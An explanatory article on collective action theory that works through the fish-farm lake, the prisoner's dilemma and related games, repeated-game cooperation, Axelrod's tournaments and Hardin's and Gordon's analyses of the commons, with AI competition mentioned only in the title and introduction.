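# Collective action theory: the prisoner's dilemma, the commons, public goods and coordination, and which of them fit competition over AI

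## What makes a situation a collective action problem?

In a collective action problem, each party's best choice for itself leads to a result worse for all than another they could have reached together. Collective action theory, the study of these problems in economics and political science, developed mostly in the second half of the twentieth century. Game theorists devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups organise badly, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who ruin a shared pasture. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who would cooperate if they could be sure that others would too. Researchers have since applied these ideas to fisheries, trade unions, climate treaties and arms control, and lately to the companies and states competing over artificial intelligence. People arguing about AI often use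 one of these models without naming it, which matters because the problems they describe need different remedies.

### A thousand farms on one lake

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a blog essay about systems that persist although everyone in them dislikes them, describes a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner. In clean water, each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that stops all of one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. The story is older than the essay and appears with the same figures in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), on the blog Alexander then ran.

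If *k* farms have no filter, then a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. That gives the following monthly profits:

| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter | Each farm without a filter | All farms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
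| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

At first every owner runs a filter. Then one owner, Steve, tires of the expense and disconnects his. The others notice that he is earning $300 more than they are, and they disconnect theirs too. Once 301 filters are off, even the owners who save the $300 are worse off than if everyone filtered. By the time 400 are off, Steve makes $600. He proposes a Filter Pact, and everyone signs except one man, Mike. Mike earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699, and the pact collapses as the first arrangement did.

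Take one owner, and suppose that *m* of the other 999 have no filter. This owner earns 700 − *m* dollars with a filter and 1,000 − (*m* + 1), or 999 − *m*, without one. Whatever the value of *m*, the owner earns $299 more without the filter, because it costs $300 and returns only $1 to its owner in cleaner water.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a term for each part of this situation. A player's *payoff* is what a result is worth to that player. An *externality* is a cost or benefit to others that the actor does not count, such as the $999 that one farm's waste costs its neighbours. Unplugging is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice for a player whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a *Nash equilibrium* as an outcome in which no player would have gained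 by changing its own choice alone.

The ruined lake is the only Nash equilibrium. An owner who installs a filter alone goes from earning nothing to losing $299. The clean lake is not an equilibrium, because any owner can gain $299 by going without a filter. Yet each of the thousand owners would be $700 better off with the clean lake than with the ruined one. Economists call an outcome *Pareto-inferior* when some other feasible outcome would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The ruined lake meets a stricter standard, because the clean lake is better for every owner.

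Payoffs include everything a player cares about, so a table of profits shows a dilemma only for owners who care about little besides profit. The objection that real people are less selfish than this therefore has some force. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, traces the essay's pessimism to an assumption of 100% selfish behaviour and suggests that 95% would be enough to change the outcome. On this lake, 95% would not be enough, at least if it means that an owner counts five cents of every dollar the neighbours lose. Unplugging the filter gains the owner $299 and costs the neighbours $999, and 5% of that loss is about $50. An owner would have to count the neighbours' losses at roughly thirty cents on the dollar before filtering became the better choice.

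Slate Star Codex's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who does not filter. A guaranteed fine of $300 a month would be enough, because it turns the $299 gain from unplugging into a $1 loss and makes filtering everyone's dominant strategy.

### Five games

A game with two players and two choices each is enough to distinguish the main kinds of problem. Each player can *cooperate* (filter) or *defect* (not filter). Game theorists label a player's four possible payoffs T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. For one farm facing 999 others that all act alike, T is $999, R is $700, P is $0 and S is −$299.

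A player chooses by comparing R with T, which gives the best reply to a partner who cooperates, and P with S, which gives the best reply to one who defects. The table lists the games in which both players rank the outcomes the same way, and leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Ordering | Nash equilibria | What keeps the players from the best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
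| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Defecting pays more whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | R > T ≥ P > S | Both cooperate; both defect | Doubt about whether the other will cooperate |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects and the other cooperates, either way round | Each holds out for the other to give way, and both may hold out |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect | Nothing: both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation |
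| Harmony | R highest, S > P | Both cooperate | Nothing: cooperating pays more whatever the other does |

The price of a filter determines which of three of these games the lake owners face. At any price between $1 and $1,000 a month, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If a filter cost fifty cents a month, each owner would install one just to protect their own fish, and the game would be harmony. At $1,200, every farm would lose $200 a month by having a clean lake, so the owners would all prefer the dirty one, and the game would be deadlock. The owners would then have no collective action problem among themselves, though an outsider might still object to the state of the water.

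The lake example can also illustrate the stag hunt and chicken if the pollution works differently. For the stag hunt, suppose a single unfiltered farm spreads a disease that kills every fish in the lake. An owner whose neighbours all filter now earns $700 by filtering and nothing by unplugging, and so has no reason to unplug. But an owner who filters while somebody else does not loses $300, so one who doubts the others may well unplug to save the money. *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions*, a textbook chapter, introduces the stag hunt with the example of group work that succeeds only if every member contributes.

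The lake becomes a game of chicken if it has only two farms and a single $300 filter cleans the water for both. If the owners split the cost, each is left with $850. If only one pays, that owner is left with $700 and the other with $1,000, and if nobody pays, both get nothing. Each owner would much rather the other paid, but would pay the whole bill rather than lose the fish. *Social Dilemmas*, an online textbook chapter, describes parents in the same position when a school asks them for party refreshments. They would most like someone else to bring everything, would otherwise bring some, and would bring it all rather than have no party.

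By the definition at the start, the prisoner's dilemma is always a collective action problem. The stag hunt becomes one when the players settle on mutual defection, and chicken does when both refuse to yield. Real rivals may also rank the outcomes differently from each other, and one player's preferences can be enough to prevent cooperation. If one side would defect whatever happens, the other will defect too, even if it would have cooperated with a willing partner.

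### Four kinds of goods

The games specify payoffs but not their source. For shared goods, the payoffs usually result from two properties. A good is *excludable* if someone can stop people who do not pay from using it, and *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
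| **Not rival** | Club good: a subscription television channel | Public good: a storm-warning siren |

Sellers can charge for a good if they can exclude people who don't pay, which gives those who want it a reason to pay. Without exclusion, people can free-ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to its cost. As a result, they may supply too little of a public good, such as a warning siren that alerts everyone whether or not they paid. They may also take too much from a common-pool resource, as Hardin's herders do when they add animals to the pasture.

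The lake fits both descriptions. Clean water is a public good for the thousand farms, and each filter contributes to it. The lake's capacity to absorb waste is a common-pool resource, and each farm without a filter uses some of it up. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the first description draws attention to paying for filters as a remedy, and the second to rationing waste.

Law and technology can move a good from one cell of the table to another. Broadcast television was a public good for anyone with an aerial until encryption let companies sell it by subscription. Slate Star Codex picked fish farming for its story because the usual change of this kind, selling the lake off in private plots, does not help there. Waste still drifts from one plot to the next.

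The type of good does not determine which game people face. Clean water is a public good in every version of the lake above, but the owners face a prisoner's dilemma if each filter helps a little, a stag hunt if one leak ruins the lake, and chicken if one filter is enough for everyone.

### What "multipolar trap" covers

Alexander's essay also popularised the term *multipolar trap*, for a situation in which competition among many parties forces each to sacrifice something they all value. In the essay's general account, competitors striving for one thing can gain on one another by giving up something else. Those who do so get ahead and the rest fall behind or vanish, until everyone left has made the sacrifice and is in about the same relative position as before, but worse off. The essay applies this account to the prisoner's dilemma, fish farms, sweatshops and cancer, among other things. The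 account is vivid and often accurate about how such situations end, but it is too broad as a diagnosis, as three of the essay's other examples show.

An imaginary country has two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. While the others enforce the rules, each citizen does best by obeying. If the others stopped, nobody would want to carry on, so no one would be tempted to abandon the better outcome. The citizens are therefore in a stag hunt with many players, stuck at the bad equilibrium.

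In Nintil's reply, somebody tells the family over dinner that the system is senseless. The relatives agree, and they do not really expect to kill each other. They talk to friends, the friends talk to theirs, and the rules lapse. Nintil admits that this brings in families and friendships that the original rules left out, and says little about the danger to whoever speaks first. But talking is the right sort of remedy for this trap. It would not solve the fish farmers' problem, because they already agreed that filters are an excellent idea when they signed the pact, and each would still gain $299 by unplugging his own.

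Arms races are harder to classify. Alexander observes that any country which neglects its defences risks invasion by one that did not, so all of them pay for weapons that they would prefer nobody had. This means that it is better to arm if the other side does, so P is greater than S, but it does not settle whether T is greater than R. For a government that would conquer or bully a disarmed neighbour, T is greater than R, and two such governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. For governments that only want to be safe, R is greater than T, and they are in a stag hunt. Nintil treats arms races as stag hunts because they have two equilibria, one peaceful and one with heavy spending. That may be true of some pairs of states and not others, and we cannot tell which from the size of their arsenals.

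The essay's rats, which are in neither position, live on an island with plenty of food and compose works of art until their numbers outgrow the supply. Then one sect drops art to spend more time foraging and loses fewer of its young than the others, and after some generations no rat composes anything. This can happen without any rat weighing its options. An owner on Alexander's lake who keeps filtering only earns less than the neighbours, at least for a while, but a rat lineage that keeps composing dies out, so the majority's scruples offer no lasting protection. A rule that saved the art would have to bind every sect, including any that arose later.

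These distinctions matter in practice, even when a player is quite certain the other will cooperate. In a stag hunt, that certainty is enough, because cooperating is now the player's best reply. A promise that both sides can trust therefore solves the problem, and Schelling's work on assurance starts from there. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defection remains as attractive as before, so only a change in the payoffs, such as the king's fine, will help. In chicken, certainty makes matters worse, because a player who knows the other will give way does best by holding out. In deadlock, the two players have nothing to agree on.

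Outside observers mostly see what the players do, which may not reveal which game they are in. Two rivals who are both defecting may be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of all three. They could also be in a game of chicken, with each holding out for the other to yield. To tell these games apart, an observer has to know what each rival would do if it were sure the other would hold back, and whether each would rather both held back than both defected.

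## How does the prisoner's dilemma work, and when does repetition solve it?

The prisoner's dilemma began with an experiment in which two people played it a hundred times in a row. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a centre for research on military strategy, wanted to know whether people would settle on a game's Nash equilibrium when both could earn more by doing something else. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs they used, in pennies per round, with player 1's first:

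| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The game favours player 2, but T > R > P > S holds for both players. Truth on the Market (2008), an economics blog, identifies the players as the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams of RAND. In a story that Econlib (2013) reprints, Alchian was slower to cooperate than Williams, which would make him player 1.

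If both players had defected in every round, as the equilibrium requires, player 1 would have earned nothing and player 2 would have earned 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, player 1 cooperated 68 times and player 2 78 times. Those counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. Player 1 resented player 2's larger share and occasionally defected, and player 2 usually retaliated in the next round. Both kept logs, and player 2's includes the remark "The stinker." Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Player 1 defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

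Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction. They thought a rule of splitting the difference explained the play better, and *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed adding such a rule to the theory. John Nash, whose equilibrium they were testing, objected to the design. He wrote that the two men had played one long game, in which each could react to what the other had done, rather than a hundred separate games. To test the prediction for a single round, he argued, the experimenters should have rotated the opponents and told nobody the others' choices until the end. Nash was still surprised at how much money the pair had failed to collect. Flood and Dresher printed his comments and kept their interpretation, but most later work on repetition starts from Nash's.

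### Why both prisoners confess

A few months later, Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first appearance in print of the name "prisoner's dilemma" to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though Tucker often gets credit for the name.

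In the usual version, police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. Suppose each serves one year on a minor charge if both stay silent, and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten.

A prisoner who confesses goes free instead of serving one year if the partner stays silent, and serves five years instead of ten if the partner also confesses. Confessing is better in both cases, so the prisoner doesn't need to predict the partner's choice or know the partner's preferences. The partner reasons the same way, so both confess and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

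Letting the prisoners talk would not by itself solve their problem, though people often assume it would because the two are held in separate cells. If they met and swore to stay silent, they would face the same sentences as before, and the promise would fail for the same reason as the fish farmers' Filter Pact. Talk can help if breaking a promise is painful in itself, or if friends outside will punish an informer, but then the payoffs have changed and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. It can also help if the two will face each other again.

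### A last round that both can see

When the game is repeated, a player who defects now can lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds. In theory, though, this deters neither player if both know which round is the last. If the last round is round 100, both defect in it, as they would in a single game, because there are no later rounds to protect. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

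Alchian and Williams both worried about the final moves, yet their cooperation broke down only in the last two rounds. They were not necessarily confused, because the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also stay certain after dozens of rounds of cooperation, which the argument rules out. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt can be enough to make the argument fail. If a rational player thinks there is some chance that the other copies their opponent's previous move, both may cooperate until shortly before the end.

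Some philosophers have extended the argument, claiming that any known upper limit on the number of rounds rules out cooperation. On this view, a shopkeeper and a customer should cheat each other on their first deal because they can be sure they will never do a trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this requires them to know, years ahead, the exact day on which further deals will become too unlikely to matter. In practice, a final round undermines cooperation most when it is close and both sides know it is coming.

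### How much the future has to count

Now suppose nobody knows which round will be the last. Let δ (delta) be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for the chance of another round, the player's patience, or the two multiplied together.

Both players adopt *grim trigger*, a strategy that Nash described in his comments to Flood and Dresher: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Facing such a partner, a player who always cooperates can expect

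R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating today, and the denominator is how far that player's payoff falls once the punishment begins. A player who cheats later faces the same comparison then, so the condition covers every round. The threat is also credible, because once both players expect permanent defection, defecting is each one's best reply.

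The most common payoffs in this literature are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a threshold of (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Value of cooperating throughout | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

When the players' payoffs differ, so do their thresholds for δ. In Flood and Dresher's game, grim trigger could have sustained cooperation only if δ was at least 1/2 for player 1 and at least 2/3 for player 2.

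### Too many equilibria

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible, but defecting in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. If the other side will defect whatever a player does, that player gains nothing by cooperating.

There are many more equilibria between these two. According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, which in this game is P. Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every second round, and both will defect forever if either departs from the pattern. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.5 points a round and the second averages 4. At a weight of 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because the exploited player prefers 1.5 points a round to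 the 1 point a round that would follow from defecting.

Repetition can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. If δ = 0.75 and each player can choose only between grim trigger and constant defection, two grim-trigger players get 12 points each and two constant defectors get 4 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 8 and the grim-trigger player gets 3. These payoffs have the same ordering as those in a stag hunt.

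A player's best choice now depends on what the other seems likely to do. At a weight of 0.5, grim trigger is worth playing only if the other is certain to play it too. At 0.6, a 50% chance that the other will play it is enough, at 0.75 a 20% chance, and at 0.9 about 6%. The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the grim-trigger condition, but it matters here because the lower it is, the more a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects.

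### Large prizes, hidden cheating and crowds

Even when players care a lot about future rounds, a large enough immediate gain can make cheating worthwhile. At a weight of 0.9, permanent punishment takes 2 points a round from a cheat from the next round onwards. That loss is worth 18 points today, so a player does better by cheating if the immediate gain is above 18. If R and P stay at 3 and 1, the weight needed to sustain cooperation is 0.9 when T is 21 and 0.99 when T is 201. Punishment is weaker still if the cheat can drive the other player out of the game, since nobody is left to inflict it.

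The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends dividing a single large dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end. For example, two traders who distrust each other could exchange goods one crate at a time, so that neither can ever gain more than a crate by cheating. They should not fix the number of crates in advance, because a known last crate would bring back the problem of the final round.

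Slow detection also favours the cheat, who collects T in every round until the defection is discovered. If discovery takes *k* rounds, the condition for cooperation becomes δ^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If the right-hand side is one half, the minimum weight δ rises from 0.5 when detection takes one round to 0.71 when it takes two, 0.87 when it takes five and 0.93 when it takes ten. If nobody ever discovers the defection, no weight below 1 is enough.

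Players may also see cheating where there was none. Under grim trigger, one misread move ends cooperation for good. Errors also disrupt milder strategies such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When both players use it, one error makes them take turns defecting. Over a long game with occasional errors, they score no better on average than if they chose at random. With the usual payoffs, that is 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 when both always cooperate.

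With many players, it is hard to punish only the cheater. Under grim trigger on the lake with a thousand fish farms, all the other owners respond to one unplugged filter by unplugging theirs for good. An owner who cheats gains $299 this month and loses $700 in every later month, so if filters never break down, a weight of 0.3 on the next month is enough to deter cheating. But if each filter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in any month, and neighbours cannot tell a breakdown from cheating, there is a 63% chance that a breakdown in the first month will set off the punishment and the lake will be lost.

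A more measured response also hurts owners who did not cheat. Each neighbour who retaliates costs the cheat only $1 a month, so it takes 299 of them to cancel the gain. That leaves 300 farms polluting, and the earnings of the 700 owners who kept their filters on fall from $700 a month to $400. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys models of large populations and emphasises how much cooperation depends on what people can learn about one another and which rewards and punishments they can use. Fining only the cheat would avoid harming the others, but somebody has to be able to impose the fine.

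### Axelrod's tournaments

If so many strategies can be in equilibrium, which one should a player choose? Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. He used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ranked the programs by average score. Fourteen people entered, and the winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs. The entrants knew Tit for Tat had won the first time, and it won again.

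Axelrod thought Tit for Tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, and is easy to understand. It cannot outscore an opponent in any single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won because both players tended to score well in its matches.

Later work supports a narrower conclusion than the popular one drawn from these results, that reciprocity is simply the best way to play. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which adds ways of escaping from cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could well have produced a different winner.

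The mix of programs in the tournament also helped Tit for Tat. They cooperated in 75% of moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with the previous winner. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, Tit for Tat lost its lead, and Borufsen's program finished ahead of it in tenth place. In a field of 272 programs without such errors, Borufsen's came sixteenth, the highest of the original entries. Strategies that researchers had trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and they appear to have gained by exploiting weaker opponents. With only one to four new programs added to the original field, though, Tit for Tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on how many were added.

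Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. In the standard format, Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking. In tournaments where matches could end at any time, strategies that mostly defect ranked highest once the chance of ending reached about 10% a round. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs even when that chance is 50%. Defection probably did well at 10% because a random selection includes many strategies that do not punish it, and a defector can exploit them.

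Organisers of an anniversary tournament in 2004 allowed multiple entries, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another. Most were designed to give up points so that a few others would score higher, and the team took the top three places. A strategy's rank depends on the other entries, so tournament rankings are a risky source of advice for life.

### What people do in the laboratory

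Tournaments measure how well programs score, not how people behave, and early experiments with people were discouraging. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, noted that recent studies had found little cooperation even with repetition, and attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced a random ending, which let them set the chance of another round. Raising it from 10.5% to 89.5% increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%.

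Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that much of the explanation was inexperience. Roth and Murnighan's subjects had played one repeated game under each set of conditions. In later experiments, people played many in succession, usually with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how often players would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

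| Chance of another round | In their first repeated game | In their seventh | In their fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round, while experienced players respond strongly. For these payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold is a one-third chance of another round. With practice, cooperation declines when the chance is below that threshold and grows when it is well above it.

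The condition is less useful for predicting what a particular group will do. Across all the experiments, 14% of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when the condition was not met, and 49% did when it was, so about half still defected where cooperation was an equilibrium. Players' confidence in their partners explains some of this. Where grim trigger was the better choice for someone who gave the partner a 50% chance of playing it, 56% cooperated, and the share was higher still where a lower chance was enough. Even so, with an 87.5% chance of another round, 86% of players cooperated in one experiment and only about a third did in two others, where a player who cooperated alone lost more. These results are a good reason not to assume, as economists often do, that players will find the best equilibrium available to them.

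People were also 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. Most people's play fits one of three simple strategies: constant defection, grim trigger or Tit for Tat. When experimenters add errors or give players less clear information, many switch to more lenient strategies, which wait for a second or third sign of defection before punishing, or return to cooperation after punishing. Many people still cooperate at the start, but in some of these experiments few pairs cooperate to the end.

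The evidence on games with a known ending is more mixed. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of known length, as the theory predicts. A later experiment, in which players contributed to a shared fund, found no difference in the overall level of cooperation between the two. But in games of known length, cooperation reliably collapses near the end, much as it did between Alchian and Williams.

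Kindness seems to explain little of the cooperation in repeated games. In one of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, people who gave more money to strangers in a separate task also cooperated more when the game was likely to end too soon to sustain cooperation, but not when it was likely to last long enough. When asked for their reasons, most players said they wanted to earn the most in the long run. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, a more recent experiment in which people played against computer programs, cognitive ability predicted who played optimally and who made mistakes, while non-cognitive traits predicted a persistent tendency to cooperate.

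## Why is a resource open to everyone overused?

Repetition helps most when a few players can watch and punish one another, but a pasture or fishing ground may have hundreds of users, and newcomers may keep arriving. The best-known account of how such places become overused is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay in *Science*.

### The herdsman's sum

Hardin imagines a pasture open to all. For centuries, war, poaching and disease may keep the herds small enough for the land to support them. Once those checks weaken, each herdsman considers adding one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin writes as nearly +1. The animal would also add to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part is only a fraction of −1. Because his gain exceeds his loss, he adds the animal, and then another. Hardin concludes that the other herdsmen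 will do the same and that they will all be ruined.

The essay is mainly about population, and the herdsmen are an illustration. It opens with two writers who had concluded that the nuclear arms race had no technical solution. Hardin defines a technical solution as one that needs new techniques from the natural sciences but little or no change in people's values or morality. He argues that overpopulation has no technical solution either, because new strains of wheat or farms in the sea would not let people escape it while they stayed free to have as many children as they liked. He thinks a welfare state makes the problem worse by passing some of the cost of a large family on to everyone else. He also argues that appeals to conscience would fail, because the people who responded to them would leave fewer descendants than the people who did not.

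This part of the argument now looks weak. The herdsman adds animals because other people bear most of the loss, but parents bear much of the cost of raising their own children. Hardin observed that no prosperous population had settled at zero growth. Birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, mostly without coercion.

The essay's remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. Hardin chose the word "coercion" to be candid, but most of his examples, which include taxes, parking meters and private property, are milder than the word suggests. He admits that private property combined with inheritance is unjust, but considers that injustice better than ruin.

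### One pasture, worked through

Hardin gives no figures beyond +1 and −1, but we can use a small model to calculate how many animals the herdsmen will keep and how much they will lose. Suppose that an animal's value in dollars is 120 minus the total number of animals on the pasture, because more animals mean less grass for each, and that animals cost nothing to keep.

With *N* animals, the pasture yields *N*(120 − *N*) dollars. One more animal brings in about 120 − *N* dollars and takes $1 off the value of each of the *N* animals already there. The total therefore stops growing at 60 animals, when 120 − *N* = *N*. Each animal is then worth $60, for a total of $3,600.

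A herder who owns *x* of the animals does a different sum. One more animal still brings in about 120 − *N*, but the herder loses only $1 on each of his own *x* animals, and the rest of the loss falls on the neighbours. He stops adding animals when

*x* = 120 − *N*.

If *n* herders have equal herds, then *N* = *nx*. Substituting this gives

**_x_ = 120/(_n_ + 1) animals each, and _N_ = 120_n_/(_n_ + 1) in all.**

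Each animal is then worth 120/(*n* + 1) dollars, so the pasture yields 14,400*n*/(*n* + 1)².

| Herders | Animals each | Animals in all | Value of one animal | Value of all animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | $60 | $3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | $40 | $3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | $20 | $2,000 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | $10 | $1,100 |
| Open access | – | 120 | $0 | $0 |

A single owner keeps the number of animals that gets the most from the pasture, because the whole loss from overgrazing would fall on that owner. Two herders waste 11% of what the pasture could yield, five waste 44% and eleven waste 69%. The loss grows gradually with the number of herders, but a group of fixed size always keeps some of the yield.

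Two herders with 30 animals each, 60 in total, earn $1,800 each. If one adds a single animal, that herder's income rises by $29 and the neighbour's falls by $30. With 45 animals, the first herder would earn even more, $2,025, while the neighbour would earn $1,350. The neighbour's best reply is then to keep 37 or 38 animals, and after a few more adjustments each herder keeps about 40, for a total of about 80.

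In this example, Hardin's +1 and −1 are roughly right only at about 60 animals, when the next one is worth $59 and reduces the total value of the others by $60. Below 60, an extra animal adds more value than it takes from the others. At 80, the next animal is worth $39 but costs the others $80, about twice its own worth.

This pasture is not a prisoner's dilemma with many players, although people often call the commons one, because no herder has a dominant strategy. A herder's best number of animals is half of what remains after subtracting the others' animals from 120, so it is 60 if the others keep none, 40 if they keep 40, and 20 if they keep 80. The lake with a thousand fish farms is a prisoner's dilemma, because an owner gains $299 by going without a filter whatever the neighbours do.

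The pasture can still contain a prisoner's dilemma. If two herders can choose only between certain herd sizes, which game they face depends on the sizes:

| Herd sizes allowed | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 40 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $1,600 | $1,500 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 or 50 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $1,200 | Chicken |

In the second game, a herder whose neighbour keeps 50 animals does better with 30 than with 50, because the grass is already so poor. The same effect makes voluntary restraint less effective. If one of the two herders cuts back from 40 animals to 30, the other does best by expanding from 40 to 45, which replaces half of the animals removed.

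### What Gordon proved

Hardin took the example of the pasture from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who published two lectures on population in 1833. Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" compared with those in enclosed fields. EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* quotes him as saying that a man who puts more cattle into his own field takes the grass they eat from his original stock. If he puts them on a common, they take most of their grass from other people's cattle.

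*The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon in which two US government biologists made the same observation about fishing. If a canner spares fish so that they can spawn, they wrote, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" the fish he leaves.

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon published the first full analysis. He had surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island for the Canadian government in 1951, and found many more lobster traps and fishermen than before but no larger catch. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no *rent*, meaning income beyond the cost of the work. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin mentioned neither Gordon nor Anthony Scott, who extended Gordon's analysis in 1955.

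Gordon's reasoning explains the last row of the pasture table. A newcomer with one animal has no others that would lose value, so they join as long as that animal will be worth more than it costs. People keep arriving until the average animal is worth only what it costs. The best number is lower, because it is reached when one more animal would add only its cost to the herd's total value.

Suppose now that an animal costs $20 to keep. The most profitable herd is 50 animals, each worth $70, for a total profit of $2,500. Under open access, the herd grows to 100 animals, each worth only the $20 it costs to keep, so nobody makes any profit. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy," Gordon wrote, even though they work one of the richest resources in the world.

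Hardin asserted that herdsmen add animals without limit until they ruin the land. Gordon proved the narrower claim that free entry continues until the profit is gone. The land or the fish may survive this quite well. Karpoff's main complaint is that Hardin looked for the tragedy in the exhaustion of the resource and so missed the value that people waste in competing for it. Even two boats racing to the best spot waste some of that value. Karpoff also qualifies Gordon's result: when some fishermen are better at their work than others, the waste is less than total, because the better ones still earn a profit.

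Gordon's result also makes Hardin's point about technology more precise. If better grass raised an animal's value to 240 minus the number grazing, and animals again cost nothing, newcomers would arrive until there were 240 animals, each worth nothing. Under open access, better grass attracts more animals and leaves nobody richer. But if two herders had the pasture to themselves, it would raise their joint income from $3,200 to $12,800. Technology can also help by making it cheaper to keep people out, as a fence does.

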